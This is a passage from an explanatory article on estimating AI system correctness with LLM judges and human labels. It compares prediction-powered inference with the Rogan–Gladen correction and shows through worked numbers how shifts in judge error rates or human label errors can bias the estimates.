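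*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for how many gold-standard labels a study needs. It warns that researchers who treat predictions as gold-standard labels will overestimate their statistical power and collect too small a sample. Treating ordinary human labels as a gold standard for correctness causes a worse problem, because no sample size fixes it. Guerdan and colleagues similarly think that forced-choice labels make prediction-powered estimates less trustworthy.

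### Corrections applied to a new system

The two methods can give different estimates when developers reuse old labels for a new system. Suppose people would approve only 50% of the new system's outputs, while the judge's sensitivity and specificity relative to people stay at .90 and .70. The judge then approves 60%. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives the correct 50%, from (.60 − .30)/.60. Prediction-powered inference gives 58%, because it subtracts the two-point difference between the judge's and people's approval rates on the old system. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction for this reason, although its intervals can be wider.

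But the judge may behave differently with the new system. If the new system's bad outputs are more persuasive, the judge might approve 40% of the outputs that people reject instead of 30%. It would then approve 65% of all outputs, and the Rogan–Gladen correction with the old figures would give 58% instead of 50%. The formula divides the five-point error in the judge's approval rate by .60, which increases it to about eight points. For a weak judge whose sensitivity and specificity add up to only 1.2, the formula would divide by .20, and the error would grow to 25 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes this amplification and warns that comparisons between models can be biased if the judge's error rates differ between them. It adds that epidemiologists have long cautioned against using the correction indiscriminately.

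Errors in the human labels can distort comparisons too, even with fresh labels for each system. If people approve ten percentage points too many outputs from every system, the ranking is still correct. But people may make fewer errors when a system writes more plainly. Suppose 65% of a second system's outputs are correct and people approve 67%. The corrected estimates are then 70% for the first system and 67% for the second, although the second is correct more often. With enough labels, the difference will be statistically significant but in the wrong direction.

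### Better labels in the same formulas

The formulas work equally well with labels from an independent criterion, such as test runs or experts who have the missing facts. Because these methods need relatively few labels, developers can put more work into making each one accurate. In the example, 200 labels that correctly record whether an output is right would give an estimate centered on 60%, with a 95% interval of about 53 to 67%. That is a more useful measure of correctness than the interval of 68 to 72% from 2,000 ordinary labels.

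Ordinary human labels can still help if developers treat them as predictions. Suppose people approve 70% of 2,000 outputs, and accurate labels for another 200 show that people's approval rate is ten percentage points too high. Prediction-powered inference then subtracts the ten points and estimates that 60% of outputs are correct, with an interval of about 55 to 65%. This interval is narrower than the one from the judge's 10,000 verdicts and the same 200 accurate labels, because people's approvals match correctness more often than the judge's do.
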